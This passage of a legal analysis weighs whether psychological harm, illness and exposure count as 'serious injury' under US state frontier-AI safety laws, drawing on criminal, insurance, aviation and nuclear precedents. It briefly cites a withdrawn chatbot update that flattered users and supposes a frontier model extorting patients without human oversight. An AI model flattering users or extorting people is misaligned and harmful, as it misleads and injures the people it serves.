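The fund has to ration its money, and it usually pays only what insurers and other programs don't. But if HRSA had set the threshold too high, some people could have lost their right to sue and received nothing in return. Partly to avoid that risk, HRSA made children eligible if they were harmed before birth by a drug their mothers took.

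The fund's definition is limited as a model for the AI laws because it covers harm from the vaccine or drug, not from the disease. In one of HRSA's examples, a person gets a flu vaccine that doesn't work, catches the flu and has serious complications. The complications aren't a covered injury, however bad they are. A court borrowing the definition would have to keep its measure of severity and ignore its rules on cause.

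### Five injuries under each definition

The table applies the definitions to five injuries, assuming that each injury had whatever cause the law requires.

| Injury | New York no-fault law | Aviation | Devices and PREP Act lawsuits | Countermeasure compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken forearm, set the same day, full recovery | Yes | Yes | Probably | Could go either way |
| Simple broken nose | Yes | No | Probably not | Very unlikely |
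| Small blistering burn, healed in two weeks | Very unlikely | Yes | Probably not | Very unlikely |
| Breathing stops after inhaling a nerve agent, recovery in the hospital within two days | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Four months of breathlessness after inhaling chlorine, treated at home, full recovery | Could go either way since May 2026 | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |

New York's no-fault insurance law is the only one of these that clearly counts a broken nose. It is also the only one that might exclude someone who nearly died, which would be a strange result in a law about nerve agents. If an attack killed 5 people and left 50 others unable to breathe without emergency treatment, and all 50 recovered within two days, the casualty total would be 55 under the PREP Act's lawsuit definition but could be as low as 5 under the no-fault definition.

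### Which purpose is closest

The casualty threshold in the AI laws mainly determines what a company must assess, plan for and disclose. Meeting it doesn't entitle anyone to damages or compensation. The AI laws are therefore closer to aviation and device reporting, which alert people who can act on dangers, than to the no-fault law or the PREP Act's rules on lawsuits. The court in *Licari* read "serious injury" narrowly to keep minor cases out of court, and that reason doesn't apply to a safety framework.

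Safety reporting rules are an imperfect comparison for the AI laws. An airline or device maker has to report after one serious injury, so the definition in those rules can reasonably include fairly mild harm. The AI laws require more than 50 casualties and call the result catastrophic. A definition that works well for deciding whether to call an investigator may be too broad for that threshold. Airlines and device makers also report events that have already happened, whereas an AI developer mostly has to predict them. The launch rules are closer in that respect, because regulators consider possible casualties before a rocket flies.

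The compensation fund's definition seems the best guide to severity of all these, although its purpose is further from that of the AI laws. It includes people who nearly die and recover, and excludes small burns and broken noses. It can also include people made ill by poison or infection. A developer could more easily estimate how many victims of a chemical release would need hospital care than how many would have a permanent limp.

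The federal regulation also works better than a count of admissions when hospital beds are short, because it includes patients who needed a bed but didn't get one. California's workplace test could lead to the same result, but the federal regulation is explicit. Someone must still judge who needed a bed. For the compensation fund, an agency decides from medical records, while the AI laws leave the first estimate to the company whose model may have caused the harm.

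## Whether psychological harm counts

The federal fund that compensates people hurt by emergency vaccines and drugs may cover a psychiatric condition, but only if the product physically changed the patient's brain. The AI safety statutes have no such rule. If a person survives an attack physically unhurt but is too traumatized to leave the house for a year, a court could read "serious injury" to include or exclude them.

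Suppose someone releases a nerve agent in a train station. A commuter stops breathing for several minutes, and the lack of oxygen permanently impairs their memory. A station worker who inhaled none of the agent watches people collapse, develops post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and is too ill to work for ten months. A student who ran out of the building sleeps badly for a week.

The commuter's brain injury would count. His symptoms are mental, but they come from damage to an organ, and he nearly died. The student's distress wouldn't count, because a week of bad sleep isn't serious on any reasonable reading. The station worker's case is difficult because she has no physical injury, but she has a diagnosed psychiatric illness that kept her out of work far longer than a broken arm would have.

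### The missing "physical"

The best argument for counting the station worker is the wording of the rule on urgent reports. New York's version, on the New York State Senate's website, applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of "death or serious physical injury", and the other two states use the same phrase. The casualty threshold uses only "serious injury". If "injury" always meant physical injury, lawmakers would not have needed the word "physical" in the urgent rule. Courts presume that different words in a statute mean different things, so the threshold might cover psychological injuries as well.

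That reading would produce sensible results. The 24-hour rule gets the police or another agency to an emergency, where physical danger matters most. The threshold mainly determines what a company must plan for, and a plan for a gas attack could reasonably include people who will need psychiatric care. To adopt the opposite reading, a judge would have to insert "physical" or "bodily" into the clause, and California judges aren't supposed to add words to a statute.

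"Injury" can refer to mental illness. California's workers' compensation law, which is in the same Labor Code as SB 53's whistleblower rules, uses the term "psychiatric injury" for a diagnosed mental disorder that causes disability or a need for treatment.

The argument has weaknesses. California's drafters may never have compared the two phrases, and the matching definitions in federal device law and the PREP Act show that the word "physical" doesn't always add anything. "Seriously injured" also ordinarily suggests physical harm, so if a news report said that a bombing left nine people seriously injured, readers wouldn't take the nine to include witnesses with PTSD.

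In New York, someone other than a lawyer may be the first to argue that a psychiatric illness is a serious injury. The state must set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, including the reasons an incident qualifies, so a victim's relative could make the argument in a report. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

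### The case against

The rest of the clause, by contrast, suggests that "serious injury" means physical injury. The term appears next to "death", and most of the conduct the clause lists, such as murder or help with a weapon, brings to mind burns, wounds and poisoning. But the list also includes extortion and theft, which rarely cause physical injuries.

Counting psychiatric illness would also make the total hard to calculate. Under the standard American diagnostic manual, a patient has PTSD only if the symptoms last more than a month. All three states require an incident report sooner than that, so no victim could have the diagnosis in time. A developer assessing a risk in advance could use rates of trauma after past attacks, but it would first have to decide whom to count. Passengers on the affected platform are an obvious choice, but paramedics, relatives and people who watched videos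 of the attack can also become ill.

Counting psychiatric illness could greatly increase the casualty total. If a bomb kills 3 people, maims 10 and leaves 60 witnesses with PTSD, including the PTSD cases raises the total from 13 to 73. Many attacks that nobody would call catastrophic could then reach the threshold.

### Criminal courts

California's criminal law doesn't treat psychological trauma as great bodily injury. In *People v. Caudillo*, a 1978 California Supreme Court case, a man had forced a woman into her apartment at knifepoint and raped her. A doctor found two superficial cuts on her neck that needed no stitches. The jury found that the man had inflicted great bodily injury, and prosecutors defended that finding partly by citing the extreme humiliation that rape causes.

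The court in *Caudillo* accepted that rape victims generally suffer "substantial psychological and emotional distress" but held that this didn't amount to great bodily injury. It noted that the legislature had recently defined the term as a "physical injury". One of the judges who wrote separately found this part of the decision "troublesome" and thought that rape might itself be a substantial bodily injury. *Escobar* later rejected *Caudillo*'s view of how long an injury has to last, but the statutory definition still includes the word "physical".

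A developer would surely cite *Caudillo*, but the decision depends on two words that SB 53's casualty threshold lacks. The court relied on "physical" and quoted an older ruling that explained "bodily" as "opposed to mental". SB 53 uses both words elsewhere.

Federal criminal law covers more mental harm. Its definition of serious bodily injury includes the protracted loss or impairment of a "mental faculty", and even the lower grade, "bodily injury", includes impairment of one. The commuter's damaged memory easily fits. The station worker's PTSD might fit if it left her unable to concentrate or remember things for months, though a prosecutor would have to show that the illness had impaired a mental faculty as well as making her suffer.

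English courts have gone further. In *R v Ireland*, which the House of Lords decided in 1997 together with *R v Burstow*, men had harassed women until they became mentally ill. Ireland had done it largely with silent phone calls. The judges held that "actual bodily harm" and "grievous bodily harm" in an 1861 statute could both include a recognizable psychiatric illness. Lord Steyn thought courts should read the old act in light of current medical knowledge about the mind and body. Fear and distress still weren't enough, and prosecutors needed expert evidence of an illness. An American judge doesn't have to follow *Ireland*, but it would help anyone arguing that the station worker counts and the student doesn't.

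### Insurance policies

American courts have disagreed about whether insurance policies cover mental harm, sometimes when the policies used nearly identical words. The leading New York case began when part of a ceiling fell during the renovation of a Manhattan brownstone. The two tenants didn't claim any physical injury, but a jury awarded them $400,000 for personal injuries, including emotional distress. The landlords' policy covered "bodily injury", defined as "bodily injury, sickness or disease".

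In *Lavanant v. General Accident Insurance* (1992), the New York Court of Appeals held that the insurer had to pay. Judge Kaye wrote that an average reader might take "sickness" and "disease" to include mental illness, and that courts resolve such ambiguities against the insurer. She added that emotional trauma can be as disabling as a physical injury, and that chance may determine which one a person suffers.

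The AI laws don't mention sickness or disease, and no insurer drafted them. Kaye's remark about disability is still relevant because it challenges the assumption that a mental illness can't be grave enough to be listed alongside death in a statute.

Elsewhere, insurers have often won. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Allstate Insurance v. Diamant* (1988) that a homeowner's policy for "bodily injury" didn't cover emotional distress. A California appeal court similarly read "bodily injury" as physical injury and its consequences in *Aim Insurance Co. v. Culcasi* (1991). IRMI's *When Does Liability Coverage Exist for Mental Anguish without Bodily Injury*, a guide from an insurance publisher, quotes a Texas ruling that the phrase requires harm to "the physical structure of the human body". It also cites an Alabama case that reads "sickness" and "disease" as including mental anguish.

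A distinction in the Massachusetts case could help the station worker. The court said that "personal injury" is a broader term in insurance law than "bodily injury." The term "serious injury" does not include the limiting word "bodily."

New York's no-fault car insurance law uses the term "serious injury", and courts there have accepted psychiatric illness as one. In *Taranto v. McCaffrey* (2007), an appeal court said that an emotional injury from a crash could qualify, alone or combined with a physical one. Plaintiffs need objective medical evidence, as they do for other injuries under that law.

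The 90/180 rule suited PTSD because the illness can prevent someone from living normally for months and then subside. Since New York repealed that rule in May 2026, a crash victim with PTSD may have to show a "significant" limit on the use of a body function or system, a phrase that describes mental illness awkwardly. Even so, these cases are the closest match in wording, and they weaken any claim that "serious injury" naturally excludes psychological harm.

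### Frightened airline passengers

In *Eastern Airlines v. Floyd* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the airline wasn't liable to its passengers for mental injury alone. The passengers had sued over the terror they felt on a 1983 flight from Miami to the Bahamas, when the plane lost its engines soon after takeoff and the crew told them it would have to ditch in the Atlantic. The pilots restarted an engine and landed safely.

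The Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on air travel, limited claims to "death or wounding" and "any other bodily injury". In *Eastern Airlines v Floyd*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this wording excludes purely psychological injuries. It applied the same rule in *El Al Israel Airlines v Tsui Yuan Tseng*, where a passenger claimed psychological injuries from a security search, and held that she couldn't sue under local law either. FindLaw's *New York Appellate Court Resolves Open Question* notes that *Floyd* left open whether passengers with physical injuries could also recover for mental ones.

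According to the law firm Stewarts, the passenger in the Australian case *Casey v Pel-Air* had PTSD from the incident itself and depression from her physical injuries, and the court compensated her for the depression but not the PTSD. The AI laws don't require this distinction. Their thresholds are based on the number of people harmed, so a passenger with serious physical injuries is already in the total, whatever caused her depression.

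The EU's highest court took a different view of the newer Montreal Convention, which also refers to "bodily injury". Deka Chambers' *Psychological Injury and the Montreal Convention* (2022) describes an engine explosion on a plane leaving London for Vienna. Passengers left through the emergency exit, and a blast from the other engine then hurled one woman several meters. She had no physical injury but developed PTSD. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Do psychological injuries now fall within the meaning of Article 17(1)*, an Austrian court first awarded her damages under Austrian law, though it thought the convention didn't cover her claim. The airline won on appeal.

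Austria's supreme court then referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *BT contre Laudamotion GmbH* (2022) that a psychological injury could be a bodily injury under the convention. *Case Laudamotion*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, describes the ruling as a break with international case law and summarizes its conditions: the injury must seriously affect the passenger's health and need medical treatment. British courts don't have to follow the ruling.

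*Floyd* is weaker authority for interpreting the AI laws than it looks. Kaye pointed out in *Lavanant* that the Warsaw Convention was meant to limit airlines' liability and was drafted when courts were far less willing to compensate mental harm. New York didn't allow recovery for purely mental injuries until 1961. The AI laws require disclosure rather than compensation, and they date from 2025 and 2026, when lawmakers almost certainly knew about PTSD.

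### Mental illness at work

Employers can't easily see a mental illness or tell what caused it. Federal workplace recordkeeping rules therefore don't require them to log one as work-related unless the employee voluntarily provides an opinion from a qualified health professional that it is.

California's definition of a "serious injury or illness" doesn't mention mental illness, but an employee who needs inpatient psychiatric treatment because of work would seem to meet the hospitalization test. The station worker wouldn't meet it, having been treated at home.

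The table applies some of these rules to a person with a diagnosed psychiatric illness and no physical injury.

| Area of law | Main words | Does the illness count? |
|---|---|---|
| California criminal law | "Great bodily injury" | No |
| Federal criminal law | "Serious bodily injury", including loss of a mental faculty | Possibly, if a faculty is impaired for long enough |
| English criminal law | "Bodily harm" | Yes, with expert evidence |
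| New York liability insurance | "Bodily injury, sickness or disease" | Yes |
| California liability insurance | "Bodily injury" | Usually not |
| New York no-fault law | "Serious injury" | It can, but proof may be harder since May 2026 |
| Air travel treaties in US courts | "Bodily injury" | No |
| Air travel treaties in EU courts | "Bodily injury" | Yes, if it is serious and needs treatment |

Most of the decisions against mental harm depend on the word "bodily" or "physical", so they don't settle the meaning of a clause that contains neither. A court would still probably not count the station worker. People ordinarily use "killed or seriously injured" in an attack to mean physical harm, the laws are mostly about weapons and violence, and nothing so far suggests that any of the three legislatures meant to count psychiatric casualties. But the question is close, particularly in New York,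 where courts have read the same two words to include mental illness.

An employee who included psychiatric casualties in a whistleblower complaint might therefore have "reasonable cause" to believe in the danger, even if a court later decided that those casualties didn't count.

### "Health" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, to report serious incidents. One kind of serious incident is an event that directly or indirectly leads to the death of a person or "serious harm to a person's health". "Health" more naturally includes the mind than "injury" does, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes the point explicit. Its examples of serious harm include:

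- an illness or injury that puts the person's life at risk
- impairment of part of the body or of how it works, even if it doesn't last
- a condition that requires a hospital stay or prolongs one
- medical or surgical treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment
- a chronic disease or a "serious psychological disease"
- harm to a fetus, or birth defects

A disease is serious under the draft if it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. The station worker would qualify because she couldn't work for ten months. The student, who slept badly, wouldn't qualify because he had no disease. The Commission adapted the list from guidance on medical devices, much as an American court might look to the FDA.

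The list is far broader than anything a court is likely to find in the state AI laws. It covers even temporary impairment of a body function, and one person's illness is enough to require a report. The provider normally has 15 days to report, or 10 if someone dies, but can send an incomplete report first if necessary. This would be useful for PTSD, which takes longer than 15 days to diagnose.

The Commission published the draft on September 26, 2025, three days before SB 53 became law, and took comments until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has since moved the main deadline for many high-risk systems to December 2, 2027.

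The same year's changes to the act also restrict some uses of AI that cause largely psychological harm. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a research project's commentary, gives the example of sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent.

The draft guidance doesn't cover reports about the most powerful general-purpose models. Those models have a separate code, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives companies 15 days to report "serious harm to a person's health (mental and/or physical)" if their model led to it, directly or indirectly, or if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that it did.

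Companies that sign the code must also consider mental health before anything goes wrong. The code lists "public mental health" among the risks they should draw on when identifying a model's dangers. It then names four dangers that every signatory must assess. Three of them (weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks) are close to conduct covered by the American state laws. The fourth, harmful manipulation, has no equivalent in those laws. It means using a model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large numbers of people, or of powerful decision-makers.

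A frontier developer that has signed the code may therefore have to report a single user's severe psychiatric illness to regulators in Brussels but not in Sacramento. An American court couldn't simply adopt the European meaning, because "harm to health" and "injury" are different phrases. If anything, developers could cite the code to argue that SB 53 excludes mental harm, since the code includes it expressly and SB 53 could have done the same by adding two words.

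### Chatbots and suicide

Chatbots are probably the most common way for AI to affect someone's mental health today. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people. Many of them were surely in crisis before they opened the app, and the estimate doesn't measure how often the chatbot helped or harmed them. But if the chatbot made one in 10,000 of them seriously ill, that would be more than 100 people a week, twice the number in the casualty threshold.

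Psychological harm from chatbot conversations would almost never meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, even if psychiatric illness counted as serious injury. The model must do one of the things the definition lists, and a harmful conversation usually isn't one of them. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, but it is separate from murder and isn't on the list. A chatbot that tells a teenager life isn't worth living hasn't helped to make a weapon or committed extortion, and it may be entirely under its developer's control.

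The harm must also come from a single incident. Sixty people who become ill after separate conversations look like sixty incidents. A plaintiff could try to argue that a faulty update sent to every user on the same day is one incident. One such update was the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This argument would be difficult in California, where lawmakers removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill. The model would also still have to do something on the list.

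Even if "injury" means only physical injury, suicide and self-harm could count toward the total, because a suicide is a death and self-harm often causes physical injury. Other parts of the definition exclude them, so whether "injury" includes mental illness makes little difference here.

California and New York regulate this danger through other laws. California's SB 243, signed two weeks after SB 53, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must include referring users in crisis to services that can help. New York has a similar requirement for AI companions that detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Neither law has a casualty threshold, so both apply even when only one user is at risk.

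A developer could cite companion chatbot laws to argue that legislators dealt with psychological harm separately and left it out of the catastrophe statutes. That argument is fair for chatbots but much less convincing for a gas attack, because the chatbot laws don't cover a station worker with PTSD from the attack, and they name suicide and self-harm rather than psychiatric illness in general.

The meaning of "injury" would matter more if a model committed extortion. In 2020, a criminal who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, emailed patients and threatened to publish their therapy notes unless they paid. Suppose a frontier model did the same with no meaningful human oversight, and 80 patients developed severe psychiatric illnesses as a result, but nobody died or was physically hurt and financial losses stayed below $1 billion. Extortion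 is on the list, and one theft of records followed by one round of threats could well be a single incident. The casualty total would be 80 if psychiatric illness counts as serious injury, and zero if it doesn't.

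## Whether illness and exposure count

Biological, chemical and radiological weapons harm people mainly by making them ill. All three AI statutes list help with such weapons first among the ways a model can create a catastrophic risk, yet the casualty threshold mentions "injury" but not illness. If "injury" excludes disease, 51 amputations would meet the threshold, but an engineered virus that killed 40 people and put 5,000 in the hospital would not.

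The clause is the same in all three states, but each has its own older laws on poison and disease, so the evidence differs.

### The missing "illness"

A developer could argue that California's lawmakers mention illness when they want to include it, as they did in the workplace law's "serious injury or illness". The Penal Code (on FindLaw) imposes a life sentence for attacking someone with a weapon of mass destruction capable of causing "widespread, disabling illness or injury". A neighboring section covers the deliberate release of an industrial chemical that puts people at risk of "serious injury, illness, or death". These two sections deal with much the same weapons as SB 53, and they wouldn't need the word "illness" if "injury" already included it.

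The Penal Code isn't consistent, though. The same section on industrial chemicals, also on FindLaw, treats a plane, ship or vehicle as a weapon of mass destruction if someone uses it to cause "widespread great bodily injury or death" by fire, explosion or the release of a chemical, biological or radioactive agent. When a biological agent causes great bodily injury, it almost always does so by making people ill, so California's legislature has used an injury phrase to cover disease at least once, a few lines away from a phrase that lists illness separately.

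The stronger reply is that excluding disease would defeat much of the purpose of the weapons clause. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature gives three examples of what could cause a catastrophe: AI-enabled hacking, "biological attacks" and loss of control. If disease were excluded, deaths, chemical burns and wounds from a nuclear blast would still count, but almost the only casualties counted from a biological attack would be the dead. A patient who survived after a month on a ventilator would not count, and it's hard to believe that any legislature wanted that.

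Illinois's criminal code is particularly good evidence against the exclusion. A person can commit its offense of "causing a catastrophe" by releasing poison, radioactive material, bacteria or a virus. The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Causing a catastrophe* defines a catastrophe as "serious physical injury to 5 or more persons", or substantial damage to five buildings or a vital public facility. The definition doesn't mention illness, so if physical injury excluded disease, someone who infected an entire town with a virus might not have caused a catastrophe, since viruses don't damage buildings. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Causing catastrophe* (2016) has a similar offense, with a threshold of death or serious physical injury to ten people.

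New York also has a crime that makes little sense unless disease counts as an injury. Under the New York Penal Law's *Criminal use of a chemical weapon or biological weapon*, a person commits the first-degree offense by releasing a listed biological agent with intent to cause "serious physical injury" or death, and causing either one. One victim is enough, while the matching rule for chemical agents requires more than two. The second-degree offense, in another section, covers releases intended to injure or kill someone and to intimidate civilians or influence the government. Neither provision uses the word "illness" to describe what happens to the victims.

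Federal criminal law removes most of the remaining doubt that "injury", in ordinary legal usage, includes illness. Congress passed its product-tampering law in 1983, the year after seven people in the Chicago area died from Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. The law's definition of bodily injury, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lists "illness" along with cuts, burns and pain. The list ends with "any *other* injury to the body", which implies that everything before it, including illness, is an injury too. That wording counts against the reading that Congress listed illness because "injury" alone wouldn't have covered it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in a case about a prison beating that four provisions share this definition, including one in the law on crimes involving nuclear materials.

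The federal rules on medical devices and emergency vaccines also treat some illnesses as serious injuries. A court would therefore almost certainly hold that "injury" in the AI laws includes illness, but it would be harder to decide how ill someone has to be.

### A thousand people in a theater

Suppose a man uses a frontier model's expert help to grow a dangerous germ and releases it in a theater with 1,000 people inside. Five of them die. The table divides the other 995 into groups and shows how the total grows as each group is added.

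| Group | People | Do they count? | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Severely ill, treated in the hospital | 40 | Very likely | 45 |
| Mildly ill, a few days of fever at home | 105 | Almost certainly not | 150 |
| Infected, with no symptoms | 150 | Usually not | 300 |
| Not infected, but given antibiotics or quarantined | 700 | No | 1,000 |

On the most likely reading, the total is 45, just short of the threshold. It would be 5 if disease didn't count at all, and 1,000 if everyone who needed some response from the health authorities counted.

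### Severe and mild illness

California's courts have treated an infection as a grave injury since at least the 1980s. The defendant in *People v. Johnson* (California Court of Appeal, 1986) had kidnapped and raped a woman, who learned five days later that she had genital herpes. The jury found that he had inflicted great bodily injury by infecting her. He appealed, apparently arguing that passing on a virus could never legally be such an injury.

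The court disagreed, holding that the "physical symptoms" of an infection can support a finding of great bodily injury. It relied partly on *People v. Sargent* (1978), in which the California Court of Appeal held that a pregnancy resulting from rape was a great bodily injury, although pregnancy isn't a wound. In *Johnson*, an expert had testified that the virus was incurable and would probably stay with the victim for life. It caused blisters, itching and pain, and could lead to blindness if it reached the eye or, in rare cases, to fatal meningitis.

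The judges in *Johnson* also followed *Caudillo*'s stricter standard, which excluded "transitory and short-lived" injuries. The state supreme court rejected that standard six years later in *Escobar*. If herpes met the old standard, a pneumonia that nearly kills someone should easily meet the present one.

Federal law also treats illness as a bodily injury, and as a serious one if, for example, it creates a substantial risk of death. British housing regulations go further and rank diseases alongside injuries. Their schedule *Classes of Harm* puts legionnaires' disease (a bacterial pneumonia) in the same class as the loss of a hand or foot, and lung cancer in the same class as permanent paralysis below the neck.

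The 40 patients in the hospital would therefore very likely count, assuming they were there for treatment. The 105 people with a fever would not, because the casualty threshold requires a serious injury. Their illness is a bodily injury under the federal definition, but a few days in bed with a fever is only about as serious as a sprained ankle.

If six more people had become sick enough to need a hospital, the total would be 51 and the release would meet the threshold. Illness can also get worse over several days, unlike most wounds. Someone with a mild fever on Tuesday may need oxygen by Friday, so a developer that reports the incident within 72 hours may have to file an amended report a week later. The California Legislature and Illinois General Assembly texts both allow amended reports.

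If the disease is contagious, the count could include people who were never in the theater. If the audience infects their families and 30 relatives become severely ill, the total rises from 45 to 75, as long as the relatives' illnesses also arise "from a single incident". They probably do, because one release started the outbreak. The federal rule on nuclear accidents addresses this problem expressly by defining an event as "one or more related happenings". The AI laws don't, so a developer could argue that each later infection is a separate incident, though that argument would exclude most of the harm from a pandemic.

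### Infected or contaminated, but well

A person who washes radioactive dust off their coat and stays healthy hasn't been injured in any ordinary sense. Infection is less simple because the germ multiplies inside the body. *Johnson* doesn't settle whether infection alone is an injury. The court reasoned mostly about symptoms and possible complications, but in its last sentence on the subject it described the injury simply as infecting the victim with the virus.

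Whether illness or exposure counts as a serious injury probably depends on the disease. In Bragdon v. Abbott (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that HIV is a physical impairment from the moment of infection, even before symptoms appear, because the virus immediately starts damaging white blood cells. That case was about disability discrimination, but the reasoning would suit a weapon that spread an incurable virus, though not an infection that the immune system clears without the person noticing.

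It is also unclear whether an injury is serious when treatment prevents the worst harm. Suppose antibiotics stop an infection that would otherwise have destroyed someone's lungs. Federal device law counts an injury as serious if it needs treatment to prevent permanent damage, so the patient might qualify without ever feeling ill. A court could reasonably decide either way, but most people wouldn't say that someone who took pills for two weeks and felt fine was seriously injured.

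California workplace law supports leaving out most people in this group. Labor Code section 6302 defines "serious exposure" separately from "serious injury or illness". A serious exposure is contact with a hazardous substance, in one accident or over many years, in an amount that creates "a realistic possibility" of death or serious physical harm in the future. A worker who breathes in a dangerous amount of stone dust has had a serious exposure. If he later develops silicosis, he has a serious injury or illness. The legislature wouldn't have needed two categories if the exposure were already an injury.

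California has made the exposure category easier to meet by requiring only a possibility of future harm, where the California Code (2018) required "a substantial probability." Under the Labor Code, as published on FindLaw, a serious exposure above a permitted limit can be evidence of a serious violation by the employer. California can therefore penalize dangerous exposures without calling the exposed workers injured.

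Counting exposure as injury under the AI laws would also count risk twice. An exposure matters because it might lead to illness, and the definition of catastrophic risk already covers injuries that might happen. If exposure counted as injury, a scenario in which 60 people briefly breathe a chemical, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, could qualify as a catastrophe.

But exposures still matter in a risk assessment because they help the developer estimate casualties, even though they aren't casualties themselves. If a model could help someone infect 600 people with a disease that makes one in ten of them severely ill, the developer should expect about 60 serious injuries. Exposure also matters under the 24-hour reporting rule. Sixty people who have caught a deadly disease but still feel well may have no injury yet, but they plainly face "an imminent risk of death or serious physical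 injury". If the event otherwise qualifies as a critical safety incident, the developer shouldn't wait for them to fall ill before telling the health authorities.

### People treated or quarantined as a precaution

The 700 healthy people who took antibiotics or stayed at home wouldn't count as seriously injured. Quarantine can cause worry and cost someone two weeks' pay, but it doesn't harm the body. Moving them into a hospital wouldn't change much, at least under California's workplace definition, which excludes stays for observation or diagnostic testing. That exclusion matters because hospitals may admit many healthy people after a germ attack just to monitor or isolate them.

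Preventive treatment can also cause harm. If one of the 700 had a nearly fatal allergic reaction to the antibiotic, that would be a serious injury, and it would arise from the release in much the same way as a broken neck suffered in the rush for the exits. To exclude the reaction from the count, a developer would have to show that it was unconnected to the incident, which would be difficult when the incident was the only reason for taking the drug.

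### Exposure in international aviation

One widely used definition of serious injury counts exposure. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Annex 13* (2024), which sets standards for investigating air accidents, lists six kinds of serious injury. Five are also in the American rule, such as fractures and severe burns. The sixth, added in 1988, is an injury that "involves verified exposure to infectious substances or injurious radiation".

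The clause doesn't require symptoms, a minimum dose or a hospital stay. It does require someone to verify the exposure, so a passenger who merely fears that a leaking package was infectious doesn't qualify. It also leaves out chemicals, and would therefore not cover a passenger who had inhaled a little nerve agent and felt fine. (A literal reader could add that the definition begins with "an injury", so that exposure without any injury is still not enough. But that reading would leave the clause with very little to do.)

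ICAO's *Annex 18*, which covers dangerous goods carried by air, uses the same definition. This suggests that the clause suits accidents such as a container of virus samples breaking in the hold. It fits a deliberate attack much less well, because under Annex 13 an injury that another person inflicted doesn't make an event an accident. A terrorist's release of a germ on board would therefore normally fall outside the rule.

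In the theater, the aviation definition would count at least the 150 people with silent infections, and all 1,000 people if investigators could confirm that everyone had breathed in the germ. That makes sense for an organization that investigates only to prevent accidents, because it would want to know about a leaking container even if everybody stayed well, but it is a poor way to identify a catastrophe. The American aviation rule omits the exposure clause, which further weakens any argument that the usual American meaning of serious injury includes exposure.

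### The five-person test for nuclear accidents

The federal government has written a casualty threshold for situations where many people are exposed but few are visibly hurt. It applies to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a legal category for grave accidents at nuclear plants and similar facilities. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides that one has happened, the companies involved lose certain defenses against lawsuits. People who sue must still prove that they were injured and that the accident caused their injuries.

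The rule, in eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, dates from 1968 and has two parts. The first concerns the release, and is met if, for instance, someone outside the site received or might have received more than 20 rems of radiation to the whole body, or if enough radioactive material settled on nearby land. The Commission stresses that these levels show only that something exceptional has happened and are not thresholds for injury.

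The second part concerns the damage, which can be measured in money or in casualties. The casualty test is met if five or more people offsite die or are hospitalized within 30 days and show "objective clinical evidence of physical injury from exposure". Each element of this test excludes a different kind of doubtful case.

| Element | Problem it solves |
|---|---|
| Death or hospitalization | Mild illness would otherwise count, and officials would have to grade each patient's symptoms |
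| Within 30 days | The decision would otherwise have to wait years for cancers to appear |
| Five or more people | One unusual case could otherwise turn a small accident into an extraordinary one |
| Offsite | Injuries to the plant's own workers could otherwise decide a test about harm to the public |
| Objective clinical evidence | Hospitals may admit frightened or exposed people who turn out to be healthy |
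| Physical injury | Distress alone could otherwise count |
| From exposure to the material's hazardous properties | Someone who broke a leg during the evacuation would otherwise count |

The clinical evidence requirement does the most to separate exposure from injury. A radiation badge may show that a woman received a high dose, but the evidence must show harm to her body, such as burned skin or a collapse in her white blood cells. She must also have died or gone to the hospital, so an abnormal blood test alone isn't enough.

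The 30-day limit fits the Commission's timetable. If the Commission lacks enough information within seven days of hearing about an accident, it publishes a notice asking for more. If 90 days then pass without a decision, the event is deemed not extraordinary, unless the Commission extends the deadline. Severe radiation sickness usually appears within the 30-day limit, but cancer almost never does.

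People who evacuate or take precautions count only toward the money test, which includes financial losses from appropriate steps to avoid radiation. One way to meet it is $5 million in total damage. Another is at least $1 million in total damage, with 50 or more people each suffering at least $5,000 of it. The AI laws' property threshold is far higher, and it's unclear whether wages lost in quarantine count toward it.

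A court can't insert this test into the AI laws, but it can learn from it. The Department of Energy has a matching version for its own contractors (on FindLaw), so two federal bodies have treated a documented physical effect plus a hospital stay as a workable measure of harm from exposure. Under this test, the theater would have 45 casualties if all the patients reached the hospital within 30 days, the same total as under the most likely reading of "serious injury". The time limit would be a mistake for diseases such as tuberculosis and rabies, which can take months to appear.

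### Cancer years later

Raised cancer risk is the hardest case for a definition of "serious injury" that excludes exposure. Suppose a bomb spreads radioactive dust across a city, and 20,000 people inhale enough to raise their lifetime risk of fatal cancer by half a percentage point. None of them feels ill. An attorney general could still count all 20,000 as injured, and the developer could reply that nobody was.

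Courts have mostly refused to treat the raised risk itself as an injury. In Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley (1997), a pipefitter had been heavily exposed to asbestos dust at work. Experts thought this had raised his risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease by a few percentage points, but he had no symptoms. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he couldn't recover damages for emotional distress under the federal law on injured railroad workers unless he became ill.

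The top courts of the three states with AI laws have taken similar positions:

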